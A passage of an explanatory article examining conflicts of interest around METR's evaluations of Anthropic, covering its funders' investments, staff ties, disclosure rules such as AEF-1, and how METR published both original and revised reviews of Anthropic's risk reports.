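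Gyges also considers METR too small. It had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic had thousands. The staffing of the November assessment supports this point. The equivalent of two and a half full-time employees worked on it, which was enough to study one question in depth but not to supervise the company.

Gyges argues that free tokens are worth cash because they are the main thing AI companies sell. They do have a market value, but METR can't pay salaries with them. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected RAND to pass the money to METR, but admits this is a guess.

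METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, which addresses part of this concern. Its reasonable-person test could also cover personal ties, but METR applies that test to itself, and Gyges is the kind of outsider the test refers to.

Nine days after Gyges's post, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and used to work at Coefficient Giving, made a point that partly supports the criticism. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature because auditors need settled methods and checkable claims, and research on losing control of AI has few of either. Cotra wanted companies to publish more evidence so that the field wouldn't have to rely on opaque judgment. Six weeks later, METR had to ask readers to rely on its judgment for much of the November assessment.

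METR isn't comparable to a bank supervisor, as Gyges says, but an organization too weak to stop a company can still tell the public something useful about it. METR did this when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's risk report.

### Funders who invested in AI companies

Some critics go further and argue that Anthropic's investors pay for both the evaluators and the campaigns to regulate AI. Kevin Bass, a commentator known for attacking public health experts over COVID-19, made the broadest version of this charge in a social media post. Bass (2026) wrote that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock. He claimed that METR depended on this money and was therefore "on Anthropic's payroll."

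Parts of this are well documented. Anthropic's announcement of its first large funding round, in May 2021, named the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. All three have connections to AI safety groups:

| Investor in 2021 | Link to evaluation or research | Link to campaigning groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR money | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute |
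| Dustin Moskovitz | Main funder, with Tuna, of Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 96% of Epoch's listed donations | Coefficient Giving gave the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023 |
| Eric Schmidt | Co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which METR lists as a funder | None established here |

The grants to the Center for AI Safety went to the research charity, not to its lobbying arm.

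An investment in 2021 doesn't prove that someone still owns the shares. *Forbes* reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved Anthropic stock worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, and Gyges described it as a trillion-dollar business in September 2026. If the stake had grown in proportion, it would have been worth about $8 billion, less any dilution from new shares. This makes Bass's figure plausible but doesn't confirm it. A private foundation lists its investments in its annual tax return, and the return covering 2026 won't be due until 2027.

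Bass's claim about the payroll is wrong, since Anthropic doesn't pay METR. METR's public list of supporters doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, and Gyges, who was looking for a connection to them, thought METR had mostly ended it. However, the list gives no amounts and ends with "many others", so it isn't conclusive.

Moving the shares into a nonprofit means Moskovitz and Tuna can't personally profit from them. Groups that hope for grants still have a financial interest in the shares, because a foundation has more to give away when its Anthropic shares rise. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the same investors' charities paid for the environmental inspectors. Most people would probably want to know about the shares, even if they trusted the inspectors.

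It is harder to say how these interests would bias a particular report. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast might have pleased investors and alarmed legislators. A donor who owned Anthropic shares and wanted AI regulated could have welcomed both reactions. A lower estimate might have disappointed that donor both as an investor and as a supporter of regulation, which is a good reason to disclose the two interests together.

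Critics with very different politics have made versions of this charge. In 2023 *Politico* reported that money from Coefficient Giving was paying for AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Some critics it quoted thought the fellows were drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. Bass, by contrast, thinks the network exaggerates AI's dangers to win regulation that suits Anthropic. Bak-Coleman describes claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank," but he is mainly concerned about industry influence.

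David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in AI companies, some of which would benefit from lighter regulation. That interest calls for the same disclosure that critics want from METR's donors, but it doesn't make the grant records less accurate.

### Which conflicts the rules revealed

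The table shows how the main ties in these cases became public, and whether AEF-1's specific questions cover them.

| Tie | How it became public | Covered by a specific AEF-1 question? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath | Epoch's revised paper, then a contractor's complaint | AEF-1 did not exist yet |
| METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic | METR's own report | No |
| Cunningham's earlier job at OpenAI | His website | No |
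| Hewitt's consulting for OpenAI | His website and OpenAI's account of the model | No |
| Anthropic's investment in Goodfire | Goodfire's funding announcement | Yes, if Anthropic still holds the stake |
| METR funders' investments in Anthropic | Anthropic's 2021 funding announcement | No, according to Bak-Coleman |

METR's broad policy worked better than AEF-1's narrow question in the case of the job talks because METR chose to apply the policy generously. A group that wanted to hide the talks could have answered the checklist truthfully without mentioning them. To learn about most of the other ties, readers needed a critic to collect facts that were already scattered across the web.

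None of these cases includes evidence that an evaluator changed a conclusion to please a company or donor. The documented changes are smaller, and the clearest one was unfavorable to the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no."

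When Anthropic planned to revise its report, METR published two reviews, one of the version it had first received and one that accounted for the expected changes. It recommended that people read the first review. Publishing both let outsiders see what had changed between the two versions and why, which the National Academies' confidential review files don't allow.

Anthropic's comments have also led METR to edit its work. In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor wording changes and improved part of their method after hearing from the company, but said they had changed none of their conclusions. METR reported in its first review of this kind, in 2025, that both the review and Anthropic's report had gone through several revisions. Such exchanges can correct mistakes but can also soften criticism. Publishing the first draft alongside the final one, as METR did in May, would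 help readers see which changes were corrections and which softened the criticism.

Even a full set of drafts wouldn't show what an evaluator left out because it hoped to be invited back. The drafts also wouldn't make up for the check that Anthropic dropped in the autumn. METR never reached a conclusion about how the company divides its computing power, so there was no finding to change.
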